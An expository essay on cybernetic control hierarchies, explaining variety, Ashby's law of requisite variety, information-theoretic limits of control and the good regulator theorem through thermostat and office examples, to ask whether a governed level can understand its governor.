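# Control hierarchies and metasystem transitions: can a lower level understand the level that governs it?

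## Control, variety and the three meanings of "higher level"

Cybernetics is the study of how systems use information to counteract whatever pushes them away from their goals. Norbert Wiener gave the field its modern name in 1948, from the Greek word for a steersman, and its practitioners have since applied the same concepts to machines, animals and societies. *Cybernetics and Second-Order Cybernetics* (Heylighen and Joslyn, 2001) describes the field as concerned less with what systems consist of than with how they function, so one scheme can cover both a heating circuit and a board of directors. In that scheme, a complex system has levels, and each level sets the goals of the one below.

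We can use a thermostat in an office building to ask whether a lower level can understand the level that governs it. The building manager turns the dial from 21 degrees to 18 because fuel is expensive and half the staff are away. The thermostat then holds the room at 18, but nothing inside it corresponds to the price of fuel, the staff or the manager. This may be because thermostats are very simple devices. Or perhaps anything that receives its goals from above receives them without the reasons, in which case a person inside a large institution is in roughly the same position as the thermostat.

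Most of the theory comes from a handful of people. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), the English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby set out the treatment of variety and models that the later authors build on. Valentin Turchin, a computer scientist, published *The Phenomenon of Science* in 1977. Principia Cybernetica's *Metasystem Transition Theory* credits that book with the idea of the metasystem transition, the formation of a new level of control over existing systems. From about 1989, Turchin and the systems scientist Cliff Joslyn, soon joined by Francis Heylighen of the Free University of Brussels, worked these ideas into the Principia Cybernetica Project, an attempt at a complete philosophy based on cybernetics. They published it largely as linked web pages.

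### The control loop

Control means acting on a system so that some variable stays near a goal despite disturbances. The regulator is whatever does the acting, and a disturbance is anything that would move the variable away from its goal if the regulator did nothing. Heylighen and Joslyn describe a loop in which the regulator perceives the variable, compares the perception with the goal, chooses an action and carries it out. The action and any disturbances change the environment, and the regulator perceives the result. A thermostat's perception is a single temperature reading, and its goal is the set-point, the value on the dial. It checks only whether the room is colder than the set-point, then heats or does nothing. Open windows and cold weather are disturbances. A sensitive thermostat may start heating when the room is a tenth of a degree below the set-point, but it cannot start before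 some error has appeared.

Control is more than stability. Joslyn (1995), in *Semantic Control Systems*, illustrates the difference with a ball in a valley. If the ball rolls to the bottom and stays there, it is stable, and its stability can be explained without a regulator. If the ball stayed at one point on the valley's side while the valley changed shape, something would have to be holding it there.

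Heylighen and Joslyn point out that the control loop is symmetrical. If the diagram is turned round, the environment becomes the system and the disturbance becomes its goal, so each of the two systems is trying to impose its goal on the other. The controller is the one with the power to turn weak signals into strong actions. A thermostat, for example, needs fuel to heat with and walls to weaken the weather's influence. According to Principia Cybernetica's *Control*, the controller may change the controlled system in any way, and even destroy it, while the controlled system affects the controller only by changing the controller's representation of it. Two systems can control each other, but Principia Cybernetica treats this as two separate control relations, one in each direction.

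The same asymmetry looks like a barrier from the controlled system's side. Joslyn writes that the controlled system has no access to the controller's states or actions and meets only their effects, as limits on its own freedom. This is about as close as the founding texts come to saying that a governed system cannot know its governor, but it stops short of that claim. Astronomers have access to the inside of a star only through its effects on their telescopes, and they still know a good deal about stars. What an observer can know depends on how much it can work out from the effects, and cybernetics has a measure for this.

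### Variety

Variety is the number of states that an observer can tell apart. Joslyn and Heylighen (1992), in *Variety*, give the usual logarithmic form:

V = log₂ |S|

Here S is the set of states that the system can be in and |S| is their number. Variety is measured in bits. The thermostat's action has a variety of one bit because it has two possible states, heating or not heating. A dial with sixteen settings has four bits, and a pack of 52 cards has 5.7. The logarithm is convenient because it lets us add independent varieties. In one of Ashby's exercises, a farmer can distinguish eight breeds of chick but not their sex, and his wife can tell their sex but not their breed. He has three bits and she has one, so together they have four, enough to distinguish sixteen classes.

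Ashby noted that variety depends on the observer as well as the thing observed. A semaphore with two arms, each of which can take eight positions, has 64 combinations. An observer too far away to tell which arm is which can distinguish only 36, so the variety falls from 6 bits to about 5.2, although the semaphore has not changed. Similarly, what a message conveys depends on what else could have been sent. Ashby imagines two soldiers, captured by different countries, whose wives each receive the words "I am well". One country lets its prisoners say that they are well, slightly ill or seriously ill. The other permits only "I am well", so there it means no more than "I am alive". In the same way, a set-point of 18 degrees conveys more to someone who knows what else the manager might have chosen.

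A system is under a constraint when it shows fewer states than it conceivably could, and constraint makes prediction possible. British traffic lights have three lamps, which could in principle show eight combinations, or three bits. They show only four (red, red with yellow, green, and yellow), or two bits, so the constraint is one bit. Most of what a learner driver has to know about the lights is which four combinations occur, and the rest is their fixed order.

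### What counts as a model

A model, in the sense used here, is a structure inside one system that lets it answer questions about another. Heylighen and Joslyn state the condition for a good one exactly. Let w be a state of the world, and let F be the change that the world undergoes when the modelling system takes some action. Let P be perception, which turns a state of the world into a state of the model, and let M be the model's own rule for predicting the next state. The model is good when

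P(F(w)) = M(P(w))

On the left, the system observes the world after it has changed, while on the right it observes the world first and then runs the model. If the model is good, both give the same result.

The condition does not require the model to be as rich as the world. Perception may map many states of the world to one state of the model. If the mapping still preserves the pattern of change, mathematicians call it a homomorphism. Ashby's simplest example comes from arithmetic. Someone who knows only that odd times odd is odd, and that every other product is even, knows very little about multiplication, but can always tell whether a product is odd or even from whether its factors are.

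He also gives a machine with five states, which moves from a to e, from c to a and from d to b, and stays put once it reaches b or e. A second observer cannot tell a from d, or b from e, so she sees three states: K (a or d), L (c alone) and M (b or e). For her, K always leads to M, L always leads to K, and M stays at M, so her predictions never fail. A third observer lumps a, b and c together as P, and d and e as Q. For him, P sometimes leads to Q and sometimes back to P, so the machine looks unpredictable. Both observers merge states, so his difficulty comes from which states he merges. A governed system that can distinguish only three states could therefore follow a governor with five, if it grouped the governor's states in the right way.

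The second observer, however, cannot answer any question that depends on telling a from d. Minsky (1965), in *Matter, Mind and Models*, defined a model by the questions it can help answer. One object is a model of another for some observer to the extent that the observer can use it to answer the questions that interest him. He called the relation "inherently ternary" because leaving out the observer and his purposes leads to circular talk about essential features.

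By this standard, the thermostat is a poor test case for the effects of being governed. Its rule, to heat when the reading is low, loosely mirrors the room, but the thermostat cannot run that rule on a hypothetical case and report what would happen, as Heylighen and Joslyn require of a full model. It has no such model of the room, let alone of the manager who controls it.

### Control, containment and capability

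"Higher level" can mean at least three things. In the control order, one system is higher than another if it sets the other's goals or limits. In the containment order, it is higher if the other is a part of it. In the capability order, it is higher if it achieves goals better over a range of tasks. Writers switch between these meanings without saying so. Joslyn describes the metasystem transition as the emergence of a higher-level system that controls a group of lower-level systems. On the next page, he defines a system as a whole whose new properties lie at a different hierarchical level from its parts, and his example is a lever made from a board and a rock, which contains the rock but does not govern it.

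Joslyn himself notices the gap elsewhere in the paper. When a fluid heated from below forms hexagonal convection cells, he counts the cells as new entities at a new level. But he holds that such physical systems show a kind of emergence and not necessarily control. A liquid boils at a steady rate if the heat supply is steady, but if the heat changes, the rate changes with it, and nothing acts to bring it back.

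The three meanings of "higher level" are easy to confuse in living bodies because they usually apply together. A body contains its cells, regulates their surroundings, keeping the temperature within a few degrees, and can do far more than a single cell can. But even in a body the meanings can apply separately, as when a cancer cell escapes the body's limits on growth but remains part of the body.

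A traffic light is at a higher level than drivers only in the control order. It does not contain them, and its capabilities are negligible. (A light on a fixed timer has no control loop of its own, because it senses nothing and so sets limits without correcting errors.) Any driver can hold the whole cycle of lamps in mind, because it amounts to only two bits. Being governed by something is therefore not enough to make it unintelligible.

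A chess engine and its owner also rank differently by capability and by control. The engine ranks higher in capability at chess because it beats the owner every time, but the owner ranks higher in control, deciding when the engine plays and able to switch it off in the middle of a game. The example is limited because a ranking by capability depends on the range of tasks. Across all the tasks of an ordinary day, the owner is still more capable than a program that only plays chess.

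The word "metasystem" adds a further complication, because it refers to a system that contains both several systems of an earlier kind and the mechanism that controls them. The office building, with its thermostats, boiler and manager, is an example. Each thermostat is below both the manager, who controls it, and the building's whole heating arrangement, which includes the thermostat and the manager. Understanding the manager is different from understanding the whole arrangement, so an argument that a part cannot understand its whole does not show, without further premises, whether the part can understand its controller.

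### Opacity

A system is opaque, relative to an observer and a question, when the observer cannot answer that question with its own observations, memory and computation. Ashby similarly calls a system "very large" only relative to a particular observer, when it is too rich for that observer to observe, control or calculate completely with the resources available. His example is a nineteenth-century physicist applying Newton's mechanics to a gas. The physicist could not in practice record the positions of all the particles, or complete the calculations even with such a record, but could still predict the gas's pressure. Ashby's term describes the whole system, whereas opacity as defined here applies to one question at a time, so the gas is opaque about its particles but transparent about its pressure.

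Memory can make up for missing observations. Ashby describes a visit to a friend whose dog rushes to a corner and cringes when a car passes. The visitor sees no cause for the behaviour. Neither of them can see into the dog's brain, but the friend can explain the behaviour because he remembers that a car ran the dog over six months before.

An observer cannot answer some questions about a machine by watching it longer or calculating better. Ashby compares a heavy wheel, driven through a spring and dragging in a trough of liquid, with an electrical circuit containing a coil, a resistor and a capacitor. With suitably matched values, the two turn every sequence of inputs into the same sequence of outputs. An observer who sees only the dials can learn to predict either machine without error, but cannot tell which one is under the cover without lifting it.

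An observer can thus see what a system does without knowing the purpose behind it. The reverse also happens, as when the owner of the chess engine knows that every move is meant to win but cannot predict the next one.

Suppose a tenant works in the office with the thermostat and, like it, has no control over the dial. After a few weeks she notices that the setting falls to 16 whenever the floor is empty, and from then on she can predict it. She may still have no idea why the manager chose 16 and not 14; the reason might be a fuel contract, a worry about frozen pipes, or habit. The thermostat cannot predict the setting because it has only one reading, one comparison and no record of past settings. Their equipment can explain this difference, but their place in the control order cannot, because the manager governs both through the same dial. It is less clear whether the tenant's remaining ignorance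 comes from being governed or only from lacking information, such as the terms of the lease.

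## Ashby's law of requisite variety

In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby worked out how much variety a regulator needs to hold a variable steady, and named the result the law of requisite variety. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* calls it perhaps the most famous principle of cybernetics. Ashby's proof, which can be followed using only a table of letters, shows something narrower than the popular reading that a controller must have at least as much variety as whatever it controls. The office thermostat, for example, has only two possible actions, but it keeps the room near 18 degrees even though the weather outside has far more variety. If the popular reading were true, each level of a hierarchy would have to be at least as rich as the level below, which might help to explain why a lower level could not understand a higher one.

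### A game with a table

Ashby starts with a game between two players, D for disturbance and R for regulator. Both can see a table of letters. D picks a row, R sees which row it is and picks a column, and the letter where they cross is the outcome. R tries to get one particular letter, say a.

In one of Ashby's tables, D picks one of five rows and R picks one of four columns. Every row contains an a, so R can always win if the target is a. If the target is b, R loses whenever D picks the third row, which has no b. If the target is c, R always loses, because the table has no c. R's chances depend on the table, which stands for the parts of the world that a regulator has to take as given.

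R needs only two of the four columns to get a against all five disturbances. The third column has an a in each of the first four rows, so R can pick it unless D picks the fifth row, and then switch to the second column. One of Ashby's exercises works the same way. A butler does not know which of three guests is coming to dinner. Mr A drinks only sherry or wine, Mrs B only gin or brandy, and Mr C only red wine, brandy or sherry, while the cellar holds whisky, gin and sherry. The butler can satisfy any of them with two bottles, using sherry for either man and gin for Mrs B.

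Tables like these are too easy to give a general rule, so Ashby set them aside and kept only those in which no letter appears twice in the same column. R then cannot meet two different disturbances with the same response and get the same outcome. His example has nine disturbances and three responses (the order of the columns makes no difference):

| D picks | R picks γ | R picks β | R picks α |
|---|---|---|---|
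| 1 | k | f | f |
| 2 | f | e | k |
| 3 | a | k | m |
| 4 | b | b | b |
| 5 | c | q | c |
| 6 | m | h | h |
| 7 | d | d | j |
| 8 | j | p | a |
| 9 | h | n | l |

Suppose R decides in advance how to respond to each row. Each letter appears at most once in a column, and so at most three times in the whole table. R needs an outcome for each of nine rows, so there must be at least 9/3 = 3 different outcomes. With r rows and c columns, the same count gives

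number of different outcomes ≥ r / c

If R had only one response, nine different outcomes would be possible, and D would in effect control the result. With two responses, R can at best halve the number of outcomes, and with three it can at best reduce the number from nine to three.

In this table R cannot reduce the outcomes to three. No two of rows 1, 4, 5, 7 and 9 have a letter in common, so there must be at least five outcomes. R can keep to five by choosing k in rows 1 to 3 (through γ, α and β respectively), b in row 4, c in row 5, h in rows 6 and 9, and j in rows 7 and 8. Ashby's bound is only a minimum, and how close a regulator can get to it depends on the table.

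Taking logarithms turns the division into a subtraction. If V(D), V(R) and V(O) are the varieties of the disturbances, the responses and the outcomes in bits, then

V(O) ≥ V(D) − V(R)

Ashby summarized his law as "variety can destroy variety". Nine disturbances amount to 3.17 bits and three responses to 1.58 bits, so R can't reduce the variety of outcomes below 1.58 bits, or three outcomes. The five outcomes that R can actually reach amount to 2.32 bits. To hold the outcome to a single letter, R would need at least 3.17 bits, or nine responses.

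The law does not depend on physics. Ashby compared it to the fact that four objects can form a square and three cannot, and wrote that it "owes nothing to experiment". Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, calls the law a limited tautology and warns that designers who treat it as an empirical truth may miss other ways of controlling things. Ashby might have accepted the word "tautology", since he thought the simple cases hardly worth stating, such as that a press photographer with twenty subjects that differ in distance and exposure needs a camera with twenty settings. The word "limited" is the more serious criticism. The bound is certain for tables without repeats, but anyone who applies it to an army or a government must first show that its table has no repeats.

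### Buffering

Ashby described two extremes of defence. A tortoise's shell reduces many kinds of bites and blows to the same negligible knock without responding to any of them, while a fencer without armour has to see each thrust coming and parry it. The shell corresponds to a table with repeats in its columns, because R can make the same move against different disturbances and get the same outcome.

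Suppose that a letter may appear up to k times in a column. The minimum number of outcomes falls from r/c to r/(kc), and in bits the law becomes

V(O) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − log₂ k

With nine disturbances, three responses and k = 3, the minimum is 9/(3 × 3) = 1 outcome, or zero bits, so three responses may be enough to deal with nine disturbances completely.

Heylighen and Joslyn, on Principia Cybernetica Web, call this passive reduction K. They point out that the popular version of the law, in which a controller needs at least as much variety as the disturbances, ignores K and "does not hold in general". Their counterexample is a bacterium that has only two actions, speeding up or slowing down its random movements, but still finds food and escapes poisons in a fairly complicated environment. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026), which applies cybernetics to AI agents, repeats the popular version,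 stating that a regulator with a smaller state space than its environment cannot neutralise all disturbances. The butler with two bottles and three possible guests is also a counterexample to this claim.

The variety a system needs therefore depends largely on how we count the disturbances. In *A Formal Definition of Scale-dependent Complexity*, Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam (2022) define two states of the environment as one state if they do not need different responses. By that definition, a system does need at least as many states as its environment, but "environment" covers only the differences that matter to the goal.

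A regulator can need surprisingly little variety in its responses. In another of Ashby's exercises, the bridge of a ship can signal one of nine speeds every five seconds and set one of fifty rudder positions every second, which comes to about 6.3 bits per second. Experience shows that this is normally enough to keep a ship safe, so gusts, traffic and shoals do not normally call for more than about 6.3 bits of response per second. Describing the sea itself would take more.

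### Information as the limit

Counting states treats a rare disturbance like a common one. Entropy corrects for this by weighting each state by its probability; it measures, in bits, how uncertain we are about which state will occur. Write H(D) for the entropy of the disturbance, and H(D|R) for the uncertainty about D that remains once we know R's response. Ashby's condition that no column repeats a letter becomes H(E|R) ≥ H(D|R), where E is the outcome. If R keeps to one response, in other words, the outcome is at least as uncertain as the disturbance. Then

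H(R) + H(E) ≥ H(R) + H(E|R) ≥ H(R) + H(D|R) = H(D) + H(R|D)

The first step holds because knowing R cannot increase our average uncertainty about E. The final equality holds because both sides give the joint uncertainty of R and D. Rearranging, we get

H(E) ≥ H(D) − [H(R) − H(R|D)]

The bracketed term is the mutual information between the regulator and the disturbance, or how many bits the regulator's responses carry about the disturbance. In the best case, D fully determines R, so the bracketed term equals H(R) and the formula reduces to Ashby's subtraction. Buffering subtracts a further K from the right-hand side.

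This form of the law shows why variety alone is not enough. A regulator that chose its responses at random would have plenty of variety but would block nothing. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) draws a related distinction between intrinsic variety (what a system can do) and effective variety (what it will do), and applies Ashby's law only to effective variety.

Ashby connected the law with Theorem 10 of Claude Shannon's information theory. The theorem concerns a noisy message and a second channel that carries corrections. The corrections can remove no more noise than the amount of information the second channel carries. In Ashby's translation, the noise is the disturbance and the correction channel is the regulator. The message to be "transmitted" is constancy, so it has zero entropy. A regulator's capacity to regulate therefore cannot exceed its capacity as a communication channel.

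Ashby describes a general who faces ten enemy divisions, each able to manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day. The general gets his intelligence from ten signallers, who each send 60 letters a minute for eight hours a day, at two bits a letter. That makes 576,000 bits a day, against the enemy's ten million. Even with perfect intelligence, he could dictate only 360,000 bits of orders a day. He cannot regulate the battle completely if every enemy manoeuvre needs its own response, though in a real war many manoeuvres presumably would not.

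Ashby's regulator watches the disturbance. A thermostat watches the variable it controls and acts once that has moved. In 2000, two researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proved a similar limit for controllers that observe the system itself. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, compared open-loop control, which acts without looking at the system's state, with closed-loop control, which looks first. Their result is

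ΔH(closed) ≤ ΔH(open) + I(X;C)

The left side is the entropy that a controller removes from the system when it observes the system's state. The right side is the most entropy it could remove without observing, plus the information I(X;C) that the controller C has gathered about the state X. Each bit gathered allows at most one extra bit of entropy reduction.

Touchette and Lloyd's longer follow-up, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, helps to explain why. After measuring the system, a closed-loop controller is in the same position as an open-loop controller facing a narrower range of possible states. The measurement has removed I(X;C) bits of uncertainty, and the action that follows can remove no more than the most an open-loop action could remove from any starting distribution.

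Their simplest example is a system with two states, 0 and 1, and a controller that can either leave the state alone or flip it. If the states are equally likely and the controller acts without observing the state, the state remains as uncertain as before. If the controller first observes the state, gaining one bit of information, it can flip every 1 and leave every 0, so the system always ends at 0 and its entropy falls by one bit. A controller with an action that sends both states to 0 would need no information. Such actions play much the same role here as buffering does in Ashby's law. In a chaotic system, the controller must keep gathering information. If the uncertainty about the state doubles at every step whatever the controller does, the controller must gather at least one bit per step to stop the uncertainty from growing.

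Neither bound measures whether the outcome is good. A heating system that held the office at exactly 40 degrees would eliminate the variety in its temperature but leave the office uncomfortable. Touchette and Lloyd therefore describe the ability to limit entropy as necessary for control but not sufficient. Delvenne and Sandberg later extended Touchette and Lloyd's analysis to convex cost functions, according to *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021). One such function is the squared error, which does depend on how far the variable is from its goal.

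### Several scales

A single total of bits can also hide a mismatch between the scale of disturbances and the scale of responses. A surface can deflect raindrops without a separate response to each, whereas a large impact may need a large response. *An Information-Theoretic Formalism for Multiscale Structure in Complex Systems* (2014) criticises Ashby's law for not distinguishing between these cases. The buffering term accounts for the raindrops, but it does not specify how a system must be organised to respond to large impacts.

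Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam address this by replacing the single total with a profile, C(n), the complexity of a system at each scale n. Roughly speaking, behaviour at scale n involves n parts acting together. A system matches its environment when each of its parts has a distinct response to every condition that requires one from that part. If it does, then

C(n) of the system ≥ C(n) of the environment, at every scale n

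Suppose two rooms each have a thermostat that is on half the time. If the thermostats switch independently, the pair has two bits of complexity at scale 1 and none at scale 2. If they always switch together, the pair has one bit at each scale. The total is two bits in both cases because fixing the behaviour of each individual part also fixes the sum of complexity over all scales, which Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam call the sum rule. Coordination between the parts therefore reduces variety at the fine scale. Thermostats that switch together cannot serve two rooms that need heat at unrelated times, since those rooms require two bits at scale 1, and independent thermostats cannot serve two rooms that always need heat together, since those require one bit at scale 2.

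The same trade-off applies to governments. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam argue that a uniform national education policy will not suit towns with different needs, while towns that each set their own policy on international trade will be ineffective. A higher level that makes forty towns act as one is useful partly because it reduces the variety of what they do at the fine scale. As with Ashby's law, having enough complexity at every scale is necessary but not sufficient, because a system that has it can still respond wrongly.

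### What follows for levels of control

Heylighen and Joslyn's *Principles of Systems and Cybernetics* (1994) describes the few generally used principles of their own field, this law included, as "typically ambiguous or controversial". *Requisite Variety and the Difference that Makes a Difference*, an introduction to a reprint of a later paper by Ashby, finds that many references to the law distort it or are only tenuously connected to what he wrote. The basic game has no hierarchy, since R and D are opponents and neither sets the other's goals, so the law is especially easy to misapply to hierarchies.

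Ashby adds a higher level near the end of his chapter. A controller, C, decides which letter R must aim for. If R can produce any letter whatever D does, C has complete control over the outcome without dealing with the disturbances. C needs only enough variety to choose among the targets.

In the office, suppose the manager sets the dial once a week, choosing among sixteen settings, and the thermostat decides every ten minutes whether to heat. The manager supplies at most 4 bits a week, while the thermostat makes 1,008 one-bit decisions. The manager is much more complex than the thermostat, but the law does not require this, and a simple timer could turn the dial instead. The law sets a minimum variety only for the system that counteracts the disturbances, which here is the thermostat, the lower level.

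The disturbances may come from the governed system itself, as when a dictator tries to hold a country to a plan and its people keep departing from it. The dictator is then R and the people are D. Ashby's example was Hitler, who was commonly said to have total control over Germany. Ashby argued that, under the law, Hitler's power of regulation was "just 1 man-power, and no more". He admitted that the future would have to test this claim, and thought its chief virtue was its exactness. The claim also leaves out buffering, since fear and habit can make millions of people behave alike without any particular response from the top. If the claim is right, the dictator has far less variety than the people he governs. He still governs, but much of what they do escapes his personal regulation. The same reasoning applies to human overseers of AI systems, although *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*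 (2026) presents its use of the law to criticise one-off audits as an application and not a proof.

Whether a lower level can understand a higher one is a further question. The page on Principia Cybernetica Web stretches the law to cover it, with the claim that a system can model or control something only so far as it has enough internal variety to represent it. This is true of models in one respect: a model with three states cannot keep five states of the world apart. But that follows from counting the states, without any help from Ashby's game, and an observer may still predict correctly without such distinctions, as with Ashby's five-state machine. To record which of sixteen settings the manager has chosen, the tenant needs four bits of memory, which she has many times over. (Whether a regulator must itself contain a model of what it regulates is a separate matter.)

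Regulation hides disturbances. Ashby imagines choosing between two water baths by exposing them to similar heat and cold and comparing their temperature records. The better bath is the one whose record gives no information about what happened to it. Similarly, passengers with a good automatic pilot cannot tell from the aircraft's motion whether the air outside is gusty, and the family of a skilled provider may go through hard times without noticing. Successful regulation keeps these people unaware of the disturbances, but only if the regulated variable is all they can observe. By the entropy form of the law, if a regulator removes ten bits of variety beyond what buffering removes, its actions must carry at least ten bits of information about the disturbances. With the blinds drawn, the tenant cannot feel that it is freezing outside, but she can infer it from how often she hears the boiler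 come on.

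## Which side needs a model of the other

A regulator with many possible actions can still fail by picking the wrong one, and the more actions it has, the less likely it is to pick the right one by chance. In Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Knowledge*, Heylighen and Joslyn conclude that a regulator must also "know" which action suits which disturbance. In the simplest case, this knowledge is a rule that assigns an action to each disturbance the regulator perceives. A thermostat's rule comes from how its designer connected the parts, while an animal's rules may come from its genes or from learning.

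Heylighen and Joslyn measure the lack of such knowledge by H(R|D), the uncertainty about the response that remains once we know the disturbance. This term distinguishes the entropy form of Ashby's law from his simple subtraction, and they credit the cybernetician Arvid Aulin with adding it.

They present their law as equivalent to a theorem that makes a more ambitious claim. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) set out to prove that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be a model of the system it regulates. If this is true, an office manager would need a model of the office. Whether anything in the office would need a model of the manager is a separate question, and the answer depends on what the theorem and its successors assume.

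### The theorem of 1970

Let S be the set of possible states of the regulated system, each with a fixed probability. At an airport, these might be the positions of the aircraft and the fuel in their tanks. Let R be the set of responses open to the regulator (the control tower), and Z the set of outcomes. A fixed rule turns each pair of state and response into an outcome, much like Ashby's table of letters. A regulator is then a list of probabilities p(r|s), each the chance of response r when the system is in state s. Conant and Ashby call a regulator optimal if it minimizes H(Z), the entropy of the outcomes.

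The proof starts with a lemma that if an optimal regulator responds to the same state in more than one way, all those responses lead to the same outcome. Suppose half of days are mild and half are cold. On mild days the regulator does nothing and the office stays at 18 degrees. On cold days, heating gives 18 degrees and doing nothing gives 14. A regulator that heats on only four cold days out of five leaves the office at 18 on 90% of days and at 14 on the other 10%, so the outcome has an entropy of about 0.47 bits. If it heats on every cold day, the entropy falls to zero.

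The general proof works the same way. If a regulator mixes two responses to the same state and they lead to different outcomes, it can always shift a little probability to the response whose outcome is already at least as likely. This makes the two outcomes' probabilities more unequal, which lowers the entropy, so the regulator cannot have been optimal.

The theorem follows in one step. For each state, keep one of the regulator's responses and drop the rest. By the lemma, this leaves the outcomes unchanged. What remains is a function

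h: S → R

which assigns one response to each state. Conant and Ashby call the regulator a model of the system in the sense that its actions are the system's actions "as seen through a mapping h".

Conant and Ashby admitted that some optimal regulators are not models. Suppose a building has both a boiler and electric heaters, and either can bring the office to 18 degrees. A regulator that tossed a coin between them on cold days would be optimal, even though its choice would not be a function of the weather. Conant and Ashby called such regulators "unnecessarily complex". They still concluded that model-making was now compulsory for designers of regulators, rather than optional, and that there could no longer be any question about whether the brain models its environment.

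### A model that may be a constant

The paper became famous. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024) counts more than 1,700 citations and describes the paper as misleading about what it proves. According to the abstract, the regulator will be "isomorphic" with the system, which would normally mean a one-to-one match. The proof provides only a function, h, which may send many states to the same response. Some merging is harmless, as Ashby's example of odd and even numbers illustrates, but the proof does not prevent h from sending every state to the same response.

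Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) make this objection in *General agents contain world models*. A cellar might stay at 12 degrees in any weather unless someone turns on the heating. The simplest optimal regulator for the cellar never does anything, yet by Conant and Ashby's definition this regulator is a model of the cellar and the weather. Even when h is not constant, it is only a list of responses, with no rule for predicting the system's next state, so it does not meet Heylighen and Joslyn's condition for a good model.

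The proof also assumes that the regulator can observe the system's state. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem*, points out that the problem Conant and Ashby describe differs from the one they solve. They describe a regulator that receives information about the causes of disturbance, such as a cow in a stream of icy air, whose blood grows warmer without cooling first because its skin has already sensed the cold. In their mathematics, however, the regulator responds directly to S. A device that copied the system's state to its output would count as a model, even though it would not have to infer anything.

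An outcome can have low entropy and still be bad, such as an office held at exactly 40 degrees. In the discussion of *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem*, one commenter imagines a regulator for streets that tend to fill with garbage. If it fights the garbage, it succeeds on some days and fails on others. If it does nothing, the streets are equally filthy every day, so the outcome has lower entropy. Another commenter replies that by "good" Conant and Ashby meant only good at keeping the outcome regular. That is a fair reading of their definition, but it considerably weakens the claim in their paper's title.

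Wentworth repairs some of this easily. If the regulator observes only some evidence X, but X is enough to determine the state S, the response of the simplest optimal regulator is still a function of S. If X leaves the state uncertain, and the regulator maximises expected utility instead of minimising entropy, its response depends only on the posterior, which is the probability of each state given X. In both cases the regulator behaves as if it first estimated the state and then chose a response. A table mapping evidence directly to responses would behave identically, so neither result shows that the regulator contains an estimate.

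### What forces a regulator to keep a model

Wentworth's main result adds a memory. Suppose the manager reads a long weather forecast on Monday and keeps only a short note, because notes take up storage space. On Thursday he learns which decision he has to make, and he must make it using only the note and Thursday's news. If the only possible decision is whether to heat the office, a note of "yes" or "no" is enough. If he may instead have to decide whether to drain the pipes, grit the car park or send the staff home, the note has to record more about the weather.

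The theorem requires four conditions: the regulator decides optimally; information arrives in at least two rounds; storing information takes resources, so the regulator keeps as little as it can; and the later information can pose a wide enough range of problems. The range is wide enough if any two different posteriors that the early evidence might support call for different decisions on at least one possible problem.

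Under these conditions, the stored information must be equivalent to the posterior. Two forecasts that lead to the same posterior have the same best plan for every possible Thursday, so the shortest note will not distinguish them. If they lead to different posteriors, the best decisions would differ on some possible Thursday, so the note must distinguish them. (Wentworth assumes for simplicity that there is only one best plan.) The note is a model in a much fuller sense than Conant and Ashby's, because the manager can use it to answer questions he had not met when he wrote it. The theorem does not cover the thermostat, which stores nothing and has only one problem to solve.

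Control engineers had reached a different kind of internal model in the 1970s. In 1976, B. A. Francis and W. M. Wonham published what they called the internal model principle, for linear systems whose properties do not change over time. The controller must keep the whole arrangement stable and remove the error completely in the long run, even if the parameters of the system turn out slightly different from what the designer expected. They proved that such a controller must use feedback from the regulated variable, and that its feedback path must contain a copy of the dynamics of the disturbance and reference signals. (A reference signal is a set-point that may change over time.)

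Suppose a heating controller supplies one kilowatt for each degree that the room is below the set-point, and the room loses a steady three kilowatts. The room settles three degrees too cold, because with a smaller error the controller would supply less heat than the room loses. A better controller adds up the error over time and sets the heat according to the total. The total grows while the room is too cold and stops growing when the error reaches zero, by which time the controller is supplying three kilowatts. The internal model here is only the part that adds up the errors, which can hold a constant output with no input, just as the disturbance (the heat loss) stays constant by itself. A disturbance that rose and fell every 24 hours would require a part that could oscillate with the same period.

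Wonham (2018) states the principle as two assertions about a very general class of systems, linear or not. If a controller works from the error and regulates perfectly, it contains an internal model. If a controller's perfect regulation survives small changes in the system, it must both work from the error and contain an internal model. Both assertions assume perfect regulation. An ordinary thermostat lets the room drift a little above and below the set-point, so the principle does not require it to contain a model.

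### Competence at many goals

Richens and colleagues replace perfect regulation of one variable with reasonable competence at many tasks. Their environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can eventually reach any state from any other. The agent sees the current state and picks one of at least two actions, and fixed probabilities determine the next state. Each goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between such sequences. A goal's depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. Richens and colleagues assume that for every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible.

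An outsider can recover the environment's transition probabilities from the choices of such an agent. Suppose a door opens on 30% of attempts. The outsider gives the agent a choice between two goals, that the door opens at most r times in 100 attempts or that it opens more than r times. The agent's first action commits it to one of them. An agent that always picks the more likely goal will choose "more than r" when r is small and switch to "at most r" when r reaches about 30. The outsider can therefore vary r and infer the probability from the value at which the agent switches.

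If P is the true probability of a transition and P̂ is the estimate, the theorem gives

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.3 and n = 101, the error is at most about 0.065 for an optimal agent and about 0.092 for one that achieves half the best possible success rate. The bound tightens as goals become deeper. Richens and colleagues also tested the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Their trained agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the average error of the recovered model still fell roughly as 1/√n.

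A second theorem covers agents whose goals concern only what happens immediately after their first action. Such an agent can be optimal even though its choices give no information about the transition probabilities. A system can therefore do well at short-term tasks without a world model, and needs one only for longer sequences of sub-goals.

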